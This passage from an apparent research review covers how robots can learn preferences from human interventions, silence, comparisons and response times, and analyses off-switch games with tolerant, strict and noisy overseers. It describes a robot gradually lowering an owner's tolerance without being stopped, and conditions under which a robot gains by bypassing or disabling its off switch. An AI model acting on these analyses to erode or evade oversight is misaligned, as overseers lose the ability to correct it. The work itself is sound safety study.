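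The researchers predicted that people would trust the good robot and correct it later. They found the opposite. When its movements were legible, people corrected the good robot with about 16% of its path still to go, compared with 4% for the poor robot. The figures for predictable movements were 14% and 5%. The two groups also made different mistakes:

| Mistake | Robot set to succeed 75% of the time | Robot set to succeed 25% of the time |
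|---|---|---|
| Not correcting a trial that was going to fail | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Correcting a trial that was going to succeed | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the good robot and intervened at the first sign of trouble, while they were more lenient with the poor one. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since people with the poor robot had three times as many failures to correct, but participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what fatigue would produce.

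The statistical tests on timing treat every trial as independent, even though each person contributed many trials, so the tests overstate how certain the result is. The clarity of the robot's movements had no reliable effect on how accurately people judged whether it would fail. Models of physical effort assume that harder pushes go with more precise corrections, and the study found a weak association in that direction.

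These mistakes affect how reliably silence indicates that a trial will succeed. With the poor robot, 48 of the 64 trials were going to fail, and people let about 5 of them continue, along with nearly all of the 16 successes. About a quarter of its uncorrected trials were therefore failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the good robot. Wang and colleagues report the opposite order, 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, and advise learners to give less weight to silence when a robot is competent. Those percentages seem incompatible with the rates in the table, which imply that silence is least reliable when the robot is poor.

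### Praise and blame relative to expectations

A judgement is reference-dependent if the person making it compares an outcome with a reference point, such as what they expected. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give this kind of feedback to a learning agent. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the fastest route that avoided green squares. After every step, they moved a slider between −50, a severe punishment, and 50, a large reward, with 0 for doing nothing.

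The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was identical for everybody.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step | Median |
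|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

So people tended to reward the detour if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. If the cleaning robot usually does work worth 3 and today does work worth 5, the advantage is 2 and its owner is pleased. If it usually manages 8, the advantage is −3 and she isn't. The owner can't see the robot's policy, so she has to estimate it from what the robot has done recently.

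The model also explains why trainers give less praise as an agent improves. Once the good action has become normal, its advantage is zero. Fatigue would also reduce praise, but it wouldn't turn praise for a particular step into punishment.

However, a purely relative standard doesn't explain how people treated the "alright" dogs. These dogs behaved the same in the third round as before, so their advantage was zero, yet people punished them at least as severely as the dogs that had got worse. The instructions asked for the fastest route, and participants seem to have judged the dogs against that as well as against their past behaviour.

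Later work has mostly extended the model. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a related learning algorithm converges if feedback equals the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the model and allows just over a second for the trainer's reaction time, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original. Neither result shows whether people's feedback equals the advantage.

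### How a tolerance threshold could drift

If an owner's expectations follow her robot's performance, and her tolerance follows her expectations, then a robot could gradually lower her standards without ever being stopped. A simple model shows how. Let a(t) be the quality she expects in round t, and q(t) the quality she gets. After each round she moves her expectation a tenth of the way towards what she got:

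a(t + 1) = a(t) + 0.1 × (q(t) − a(t))

She steps in if the work is more than 1 below what she expects, so her tolerance threshold is a(t) − 1.

Suppose she begins by expecting 8, and the robot's work is always exactly at her threshold, 1 below what she expects. In the first round the work is worth 7, so she leaves the robot alone. Her expectation then moves a tenth of the way toward the work she saw, falling by 0.1 to 7.9. In the next round she accepts 6.9, and her expectation falls to 7.8. After 30 rounds she expects 5 and tolerates 4, and she has never intervened.

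Better work makes her less tolerant. If the robot does work worth 9 in the first round, her expectation rises to 8.1 and her threshold to 7.1, so she would now stop it for work worth 7, which she would have accepted before.

| What the robot delivers each round | Her expectation after 30 rounds | Her threshold after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly her threshold | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
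| 9 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

If the quality of the robot's work stays at 7, the overseer's threshold falls only to 6, because her expectation stops falling once it reaches 7. Her threshold keeps falling only if the robot's work gets worse as her standards drop.

Nobody has measured this whole process. The robot-arm and virtual-dog experiments support the idea that people judge performance partly against what they have seen before, but both compared people who had seen different behaviour, and neither tracked how one person's threshold changed. The rate of a tenth, the constant margin of 1, and the assumption that expectations fall as easily as they rise are all conjecture. In the robot-arm study, people let fewer failures pass as the session went on, although they should have let more pass if they were getting used to bad work. They may have become better at spotting failures, which would hide any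 growth in tolerance.

The feedback on the "alright" dogs suggests a less alarming version of the model, in which part of the owner's standard stays fixed. Suppose her standard is halfway between a permanent 8 and her current expectation, and she still tolerates work up to 1 below it. A robot that always delivers work exactly at the threshold then lowers it from 7 towards 6, where it stops. If only a quarter of her standard is fixed, the threshold ends up at 4 after all, though it takes much longer. How far an owner's tolerance can fall thus depends heavily on how much of her standard is fixed, which no one has estimated.

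An experimenter could estimate how much tolerance changes by having two groups supervise robots that start out equally good. One group's robot would slowly get worse while the other's stayed the same, and then both groups would see identical work. Participants would also need to rate the work against a fixed description of each quality level and find planted errors, so that the experimenter could tell lower standards from inattention.

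Without such checks, the cleaning robot can't tell from its owner's silence that her threshold has drifted. At the start, her silence means the work is worth at least 7, and thirty rounds later it means at least 4. If the robot assumes her threshold never moved, it will conclude that she was always willing to accept a 4.

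## What can be learned about preferences above the threshold

Drift and inattention make the cleaning robot's problem harder, but even if the owner's threshold never moved and she watched every minute, the robot might never learn whether she prefers work worth 9 to work worth 5. This is a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity.

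### A proof of the basic limit

Suppose the owner has a fixed level trigger without noise and steps in exactly when r(x) < 4, where x is a way of cleaning and r is her reward function. Her acceptable set, A, contains every x with r(x) ≥ 4. Let r′ be any other reward function with the same acceptable set, no matter how it ranks the members of A.

1. An owner with r steps in if and only if x is outside A, and so does an owner with r′. They therefore respond identically to any single x.
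2. Suppose the two owners have responded identically so far. A robot that uses those responses to choose what to try next will choose in the same way for both, and by step 1 it will get the same response again.
3. The two records therefore match at every length. In Bayes' rule, the data multiply the probabilities of r and r′ by the same number, so the odds between them never change.

The robot can only learn which behaviours belong to A, the set of acceptable behaviours. If a quick vacuum, a vacuum and mop, and a full scrub are all acceptable, all six possible rankings of them fit any record of the owner's interventions equally well. The robot also can't rank the kinds of work that the owner always stops.

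Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, reach a similar conclusion about whole policies. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interventions, but many policies avoid them if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander only when it descends too fast near the ground, so the interventions don't distinguish landing safely from never coming down. They measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both minimize interventions. To choose among such policies, they use the robot's earlier policy.

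A learner can infer more about these preferences if it considers only some reward functions. Suppose the owner stops the robot below a cleanliness of 3 when its quietness is 2, and below a cleanliness of 2 when its quietness is 4. At the edge of the acceptable set, two points of quietness make up for one of cleanliness. If that rate holds everywhere, a routine's value is its cleanliness plus half its quietness, and the robot can rank every acceptable routine. But the robot has observed the rate only at the edge. An owner who stops caring about cleanliness once the floor is decent would stop the robot in the same cases but rank the acceptable routines differently.

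### How far noise helps

Because real overseers are noisy, how often they intervene can tell us something about quality above the threshold. A noisy owner stops good work less often than mediocre work. The table shows the results of the general trigger formula for an owner with a threshold of 4, first with normal noise and then with logistic noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Worth of the work | Chance of a stop, normal noise | Chance of a stop, logistic noise |
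|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| 7 | 0.0000001% | 0.002% |

At 5, the curves for logistic and normal noise nearly agree, and the robot can learn quite quickly. If the work were worth 5, the owner would make 130 independent judgements without a stop only about one time in twenty. Ruling out 6 to the same standard would take about 4,200 judgements under logistic noise and 95,000 under normal noise. At one judgement a day, that is about 12 years under logistic noise and 260 years under normal noise.

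The value inferred from a given intervention rate also depends on which curve the designer chooses. If the owner stops the robot 3 times in 100,000, its work is worth about 6.0 under normal noise and 6.9 under logistic noise. Data from near the threshold would hardly help to choose between the curves, because they are most alike there. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of people's preferences, also warns that when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1, small errors in the learned values can matter a great deal.

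If the robot could measure these tiny rates, it could at least rank behaviours without knowing the curve, since a lower rate would mean better work. But stops with other causes soon hide them. Suppose the owner's cat sets off the stop button in one out of a thousand cleans, about thirty times the rate at which normal noise would make her stop work worth 6. Noise helps only if it depends on quality, and the cat sets off the button regardless of how clean the floor is.

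### The same problem in economics

Economists call this the binary response model. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes it as a model in which a hidden quantity produces one response above a threshold and another below it. Without further assumptions, the frequencies of the two responses show only how often the quantity falls on each side. If the owner leaves the robot alone 98% of the time, its work was above her threshold 98% of the time, but the margin could have been 0.1 or 5.

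Even a majority of choices can be misleading about what a person prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a person whose attitude to risk varies and who chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has slightly more utility for them on average because they strongly prefer it the rest of the time. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has more utility on average.

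One response to such problems is partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski began to develop in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that the analyst starts with every value that fits the data, then reports how each added assumption shrinks that set. For an error-free owner who leaves the robot alone, the set runs from 4 to 10. Assuming a particular noise curve could shrink it to a single number, but by Manski's principle, quoted in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023), "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained".

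### Silence from an inattentive overseer

If the owner may be in another room, her silence is weaker evidence that the work is even acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that some earlier methods weighted silent stretches by rule of thumb, without modelling why the expert chose not to intervene.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model trainers who can reward, punish or do nothing. The trainer misjudges whether an action is correct with probability ε. They give no reward for an action they consider correct with probability μ₊, and no punishment for one they consider incorrect with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

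(1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋ after a correct action, and

ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋ after an incorrect one.

With ε at 0.05, the meaning of silence depends entirely on the trainer's habits:

| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

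An owner who has only a stop button can't reward anything, so her μ₊ is 1. If she never misjudges the work, each independent silence multiplies the odds that the work is acceptable by 1/μ₋. That factor is 10 if she misses a tenth of the bad work and only about 1.1 if she misses nine tenths.

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats. Volunteers, some recruited from dog-training groups, mostly rewarded the dog in 125 sessions, both rewarded and punished it in 93, mostly punished it in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid online workers usually used both reward and punishment. So people who could choose seldom trained mainly by punishing, as a stop button forces them to do. If the cleaning robot also had a praise button, continuing to treat silence as approval could easily be a mistake.

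The researchers also built a learner that infers the trainer's feedback habits. Once explicit feedback has shown which actions are correct in some situations, the learner checks how often the trainer was silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. But in this model actions are either correct or incorrect, with no degrees of correctness. Knowing the owner's habits would therefore help the robot learn which actions she finds acceptable, but not how she ranks them.

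### Thresholds that vary

A robot can learn about quality up to the highest threshold among many owners by pooling their data. To do so, it has to assume that the owners judge quality the same way and differ only in how much of it they require.

This is doubtful. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's moves in the card game Set from 1 to 10. All had the same goal of helping the robot learn to find the one correct set of three cards. When the robot answered wrongly, nine people's scores depended detectably only on how many of the right cards it had picked, seven people's scores only on how many rules its cards satisfied, and the other twenty people's scores on both.

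A single owner's threshold can also change with the effort of stepping in. Benkert and colleagues give the example of shoppers who buy a product if they value it above its price. Changing the price by a known amount moves the cut-off by the same amount. Likewise, changing the effort by a known amount moves the threshold of an owner with a gap trigger by that amount. If she can clean to a standard of 9, her threshold is 4 when the effort is 5, 7 when it is 2, and 8.5 when it is 0.5. If she leaves the robot alone at the first two levels of effort and steps in at the third, its work is worth between 7 and 8.5.

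With only a few levels of effort, the robot learns a range instead of an exact number. *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) describes the same difficulty in models whose explanatory variables are discrete. Combining several ranges can narrow the estimate, but the narrowest range doesn't always matter most. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the result depends on how the ranges are positioned. For example, ranges of 2 to 6.5 and 6 to 10 overlap only from 6 to 6.5, so a third range of 5 to 7 adds nothing, although it is narrower than either.

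All this requires the robot to know the effort in the same units as the reward and to know that the owner has a gap trigger. If the owner were a satisficer who hopes for 7, her threshold would never rise above 7, so she would respond to a 7 and a 9 in the same way even if corrections took no effort.

### Where a correction ends

When an owner takes over, the robot also sees what she does and when she hands back control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes between learning from the intervention itself, which suggests that the earlier behaviour was suboptimal, and learning from the corrected behaviour.

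Suppose the robot's work is worth 3, and the owner improves it to 4.2 and stops. If the robot assumes she chose the best possible correction, it will conclude that 4.2 is about as good as she wants, and may even rank it above an outcome worth 9. Jeon and colleagues also describe a weaker model, in which an "improvement" shows only that the person prefers the new trajectory to the old one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a correction as any change that makes the behaviour better. On this reading, the robot correctly learns that 4.2 is better than 3, but learns nothing about the acceptable set beyond its edge.

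A satisficer may well stop correcting a machine once its behaviour is just acceptable, as Spencer and colleagues' simulated expert did. Where she stops is therefore good evidence of her threshold but poor evidence of which behaviour she likes best.

To learn about higher levels from corrections, the robot must assume that the overseer carries on until she gets what she most wants. This assumption makes sense if the main effort is getting up. Once holding the mop, an optimizer would clean to 9, while a satisficer would stop at her threshold or perhaps at her aspiration level. But an optimizer who finds every stroke tiring would stop early too, as in Losey and colleagues' model of physical effort. So if the overseer carries on to 9, she probably cares about differences above her threshold, but if she stops at 4.2, the robot can't tell why. The robot also has to allow for her lack of skill,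 since many of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded were no better than what the robot was doing.

### Comparisons between acceptable behaviours

The robot could show its owner two acceptable floors and ask which she prefers. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, she will pick a 9 over a 5 about 98% of the time, so the robot could learn from a few questions a preference it could never learn from her not intervening.

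This assumes that she answers from her preferences and not from her threshold. If she sorts floors only into good enough and not good enough, both floors get the same mark, and she may pick whichever she saw first. The robot can guard against this by varying the order, but it is harder to guard against an owner who prefers the 9 and doesn't look closely enough to notice which floor that is.

Comparisons suit the later stages of learning. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. The cleaning robot could similarly use stops to find the edge of the acceptable set and save its questions for ranking what is inside it.

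What can be learned also depends on whether the owner can answer "no difference." Metz and colleagues define comparisons to allow ties, but their simulated data leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those are the pairs needed to tell whether someone is indifferent.

### Response times

Choices show which option the owner prefers, but the robot again has to assume a noise curve to infer how strongly she prefers it from how often she chooses it. Her decision time can help, because people generally choose faster when the options differ more in value to them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this relationship the chronometric function.

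The drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, explains this as a build-up of evidence. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in worth, with random fluctuations along the way. The person decides when the total reaches b in favour of one option or the other. In the version that Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)). The average decision time works out at (b/v) × tanh(bv), which gives these figures when b is 1:

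| Difference in worth (v) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

As the difference grows from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the response time falls by almost half. Response times therefore remain informative when choices no longer are.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that an owner's average preference can sometimes be inferred from her choices and response times, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Suppose she picks a full scrub over a quick vacuum in 60 of 100 choices. If the scrub is ahead among the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every cutoff, then she prefers it on average. If she instead chose the vacuum 20 times and the scrub only 5 times within the first second, the condition fails, and a few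 strong preferences for the vacuum could outweigh many mild ones for the scrub. The result assumes that larger differences in preference always produce faster choices, by the same rule for both options. Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60% of the choices in one existing dataset met the condition.

With stronger assumptions, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can rank options that nobody has compared directly. If the noise is symmetric and a person chooses z over x with probability p, where p is more than a half, their method uses the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times taken to choose z. For a p of 0.8, this is the 25th percentile. If that time is longer when the alternative is x than when it is y, then x is closer to z in value, so the person prefers x to y.

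The robot could also time its owner's answers to a simpler question, whether a floor is clean enough. Under a condition in Benkert and colleagues' paper, one kind of work ranks higher than another if, within any given time, she accepts it at least as often and rejects it no more often. Two kinds of work that she always accepts could therefore be ranked by how quickly she accepts them. This assumes that her speed depends on distance from the threshold in the same way for both.

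But this ranking may not reflect her preferences. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention, people are also faster at saying which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, and they can do this without caring about the answer. The owner might see at once that a 9 is clean enough, take longer over a 5, and still not mind which she gets. The time she takes to choose between the two floors is better evidence of what she wants.

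Silence also has no response time, since nobody records when an owner decides not to get up. To get one, the robot has to prompt her, but a quick "yes" may mean that she isn't looking, as with the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Benkert and colleagues discuss other complications. Some people respond faster in general, which a timed baseline question can partly correct, and some choices are fast because they are simple. For example, anyone can quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the trip alone, though the difference in value is tiny.

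Researchers have recently brought response times into machine learning. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied them to problems in which an agent learns by repeatedly trying options, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applied them to learning from people's stated preferences more generally. Echenique and colleagues use them to estimate the average preference of many anonymous people, even if each makes only one choice. On simulated data and on real choices between earlier and later payments, their method did as well as one that was given b in advance, while a method that used only choices had a bias that more data didn't remove. They assume that everyone has the same b, meaning that no one is more cautious than anyone else. They also note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

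### The choice of feedback type

If an owner can respond in several ways, her choice among them may itself be informative. Jeon and colleagues call this the "meta-choice". They model it by applying the Boltzmann formula to types of feedback, where the value of each type is the average reward of the trajectories it would lead to.

Suppose stopping the robot leaves the floor at 4, and the owner could instead nudge it onto a better route. With a coefficient of 1 for this choice, she would correct it 73% of the time if the new route led to a 5 and 95% of the time if it led to a 7. A correction is therefore mild evidence that the new route leads to a result well above 4. She could not have given this evidence with only a stop button.

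Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with lava, where the person could either stop the robot or correct its path. When every possible correction led through lava, the person tended to stop the robot, and a learner that considered the option the person had not chosen became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead, the learner inferred that reaching the goal was important, because otherwise stopping the robot would have been enough.

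The robot has to assume that its owner considered the other options and chose based on their results. When the simulated person chose the type of feedback at random, a learner that made this assumption did much worse. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who are poor at making this choice. They also mention that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes more effort. Habit is another reason to doubt the assumption. In the first of Loftin and colleagues' volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards, although everyone was teaching the same task.

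### Indifference or an unexpressed preference

The owner may have no preferences among floors above her threshold, just as Spencer and colleagues thought people often have none among acceptable ways of driving. The robot would then lose nothing by being unable to rank a 5 and a 9, and any ranking it produced would not reflect her preferences.

This is probably true of some overseers, but stops and silences can't show which ones. A reward function that is flat above 4 has the same acceptable set as one that keeps rising, so the proof covers both. Other data would separate an indifferent owner from one who prefers the 9 but not enough to get up:

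| Evidence | Indifferent above 4 | Prefers the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a 5 and to a 9 | Silence both times | Silence both times |
| Repeated choices between a 5 and a 9 | About even, or "no difference" | Mostly the 9 |
| Offer to replace a 5 with a 9 for ten cents | Refuses | Accepts if the difference is worth ten cents to her |
| Corrections become almost effortless | Still corrects only work below 4 | Also corrects some work above 4 |

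The offer to swap floors is the most useful of these, because it also puts a lower limit on how much she cares. If she refuses, the robot can ask for less in exchange, and if she accepts, it can ask for more.

It is easier to show that she has a preference than that she has none. An indifferent owner would pick the 9 every time in only about one of every thousand series of ten choices. An even split only limits how strong her preference could be. If she chose each floor 500 times out of 1,000, and her β were known to be 1, the difference in worth could still plausibly be as large as 0.12.

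An even split can also hide strong preferences that reverse from day to day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define "revealed indifference" as choosing both options equally often and equally fast. This shows only that the preference averages zero. An owner who badly wants a scrub before guests arrive and badly wants quiet on other days could meet this definition. She would choose quickly, whereas someone weighing two nearly equal options is usually slow. But someone who already knows she doesn't care may also answer quickly, so the robot should compare the owner's choices across days rather than rely on speed alone.

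Asking people about their preferences may also change those preferences, just as having to state goals may have changed behaviour in Selten's financial task. An owner who is asked to compare two floors every evening may begin to care about differences she had never noticed.

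## The value of deferring to a tolerant human

So far the cleaning robot's owner could always step in. A more capable robot might be able to prevent this, for example by disabling its stop button, or it might ask for her approval before it acts. Whether it gains anything by asking depends on how she decides.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has three choices:

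1. It can act without asking, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

U is therefore the action's worth to the owner minus the worth of switching the robot off. If switching off is worth 4, U is 1 when cleaning the floor is worth 5 and −2 when cleaning it is worth 2.

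A rational human lets the robot go ahead whenever U is at least 0, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 2 or −1. On average, acting is worth 0.5, switching off 0, and deferring 1, because the human blocks the action only when U is −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is exactly as good as the better of the other two options.

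The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model mistakes with the Boltzmann formula. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², its gain from deferring over its best alternative is

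σ² × E[π′(U)] − |m| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot at random.

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) derive a rule for the Boltzmann case. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |m| is at most βσ²/2, where β is the rationality coefficient and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β and σ are both 1, the robot should defer only when its average estimate of U is within 0.5 of zero. Outside that range, it is confident enough to do better by deciding for itself.

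### A human who lets small harms through

A tolerant human stops the robot only when U is below −t, where t is zero or more. If switching off leaves the floor at 4, an owner with a tolerance threshold of 3 has a t of 1. At a threshold of 4, t is 0 and she acts like the rational human. The formulas and figures for the tolerant human, and for the strict human discussed later, are original calculations from the rules of the game, not published results.

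Let the robot's beliefs about U be normal with mean m and variance 1. Deferring yields U when U is at least −t and 0 otherwise, so its value is

V = ∫ u × φ(u − m) du, from −t to infinity

where φ is the standard normal density. Writing u as m + z splits this into two parts. The first is m times the probability that z is at least −(m + t), which is Φ(m + t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The second is the integral of z × φ(z) from −(m + t) upwards, which equals φ(m + t). Therefore

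V = m × Φ(m + t) + φ(m + t)

When m is 0, acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average. Deferring is worth 0.40 if t is 0, 0.24 if t is 1, and 0.05 if t is 2. The robot gains little when t is 2 because the human would stop only about one action in 44.

Deferring still beats acting without asking, whatever m is. The results differ only when the human stops the robot, and she does that only when U is below −t, so every stop prevents a loss. This argument holds for any distribution, normal or not, as long as the robot gives some probability to values of U below −t.

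But switching off can be better than deferring to a tolerant human, who approves mildly harmful actions that a rational human would reject. If m is −1 and t is 1, the human lets the robot go ahead half the time, and V is −0.5 + 0.40, or about −0.10, so the robot would do better to switch itself off without asking.

As t grows, the robot can be less pessimistic and still do best by switching off, which is the best choice when m is below −1.63 if t is 0.5, below −0.52 if t is 1, and below −0.06 if t is 2. If an owner's tolerance grows over time, her approval becomes a weaker safeguard against proposals that the robot already suspects are harmful.

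Greater uncertainty makes deferring more attractive again. When m is −1 and t is 1, raising the standard deviation of the robot's beliefs from 1 to 2 increases the value of deferring from −0.10 to 0.30, because very good and very bad actions both become more likely and the human stops the very bad ones. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful.

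### Tolerance compared with noise

The table gives the value of deferring to four kinds of human, with a variance of 1. Switching off is worth 0 in every row.

| Robot's average estimate of U | Acting without asking | Deferring to a rational human | Deferring to a tolerant human (stops below −1) | Deferring to a strict human (stops below 1) | Deferring to a noisy human (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
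| −1 | −1 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The noisy human sometimes stops good actions. When the robot expects its action to be worth 1, deferring to her yields 0.87, so a robot that simply maximizes her utility would bypass the off switch. A tolerant human never gives the robot this reason to bypass it. Her tolerance can only make the robot more cautious than she requires, which is much safer than bypassing the switch.

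Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, also separate the two kinds of mistake. They calculate the value of deferring from the chance that the action is good, its average worth if it is good and if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. This method works for any distribution of U, but it undervalues deferring to a tolerant human because it assumes that the bad actions she approves are as bad, on average, as all bad actions. With m at 0 and t at 1, she approves 68% of bad actions, but their average loss is only 0.46, compared with 0.80 for all bad actions. The method therefore gives a value of 0.13 for deferring instead of 0.24.

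### Tolerance from effort or ignorance

A human may be tolerant because stopping the robot takes effort. In Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human steps in only if she expects the loss from the action to exceed the cost of overseeing it. That cost plays the role of t, but it also reduces the value of deferring, because every stop incurs it. With m at 0 and a cost of 1, the human stops the robot 16% of the time, so the value of deferring falls from 0.24 to 0.08. Deferring still beats acting, because she makes the effort only when it is worthwhile.

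She may also allow harm because she doesn't know about it. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The operator values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The retrieval's expected value to her is 49, so she would approve it. The robot's sensors detect that the shelf bracket is giving way, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and she doesn't treat a question as a warning. So the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls.

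Tong's solution is for both sides to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, so the operator would stop it whenever it asked. The robot in this model can only act or ask. It cannot switch itself off, an option that matters most when the human is likely to approve something harmful.

Missing information can also make a rational human stop good actions. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

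| Operating system | Worth of running older code | Worth of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. The argument that deferring always beats acting fails here because, when always asked, the user on version 1.0 also blocks older code that is worth 3 to her.

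Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often, although it never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together. Deference is guaranteed to be optimal only when the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

### Overseers who are too strict

A strict human, unlike a tolerant one, stops some actions that are better than switching off. For example, an owner might stop any cleaning worth less than 5, even though the floor is worth only 4 with the robot off. Deferring to her is always better than switching off, because she approves only actions that are better than switching off, but acting without asking can be better still. In the table, when the robot expects its action to be worth 1, deferring to her is worth 0.90. The robot would gain by bypassing her whenever m is above 0.52.

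In the extreme case, the robot can never meet its owner's threshold, so she always switches it off. Deferring to her is then worth no more than switching off, and a robot that expects to do any good has no reason to ask her or to leave its off switch enabled.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) discuss a human who wrongly stops 10% of good plans. A robot that is certain a plan is good loses a tenth of the plan's value on average by deferring to this human. Freedman and Gleave expect such mistakes to become more common as plans get longer and harder to judge. Asking about one small step at a time would reduce the mistakes, but an assistant that asked for approval before picking up each mug would be nearly useless.

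A stop can also end more than the human wants. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. If the robot proposes the first action and the human orders it to shut off, the robot does better by staying on and proposing the second. They solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot off. If she still shuts it off, the robot can infer that nothing else it could propose is worth doing.

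### Options the human cannot tell apart

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human tells the robot some of her preferences. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes random mistakes, deferring can be best only if the robot is uncertain about her utility.

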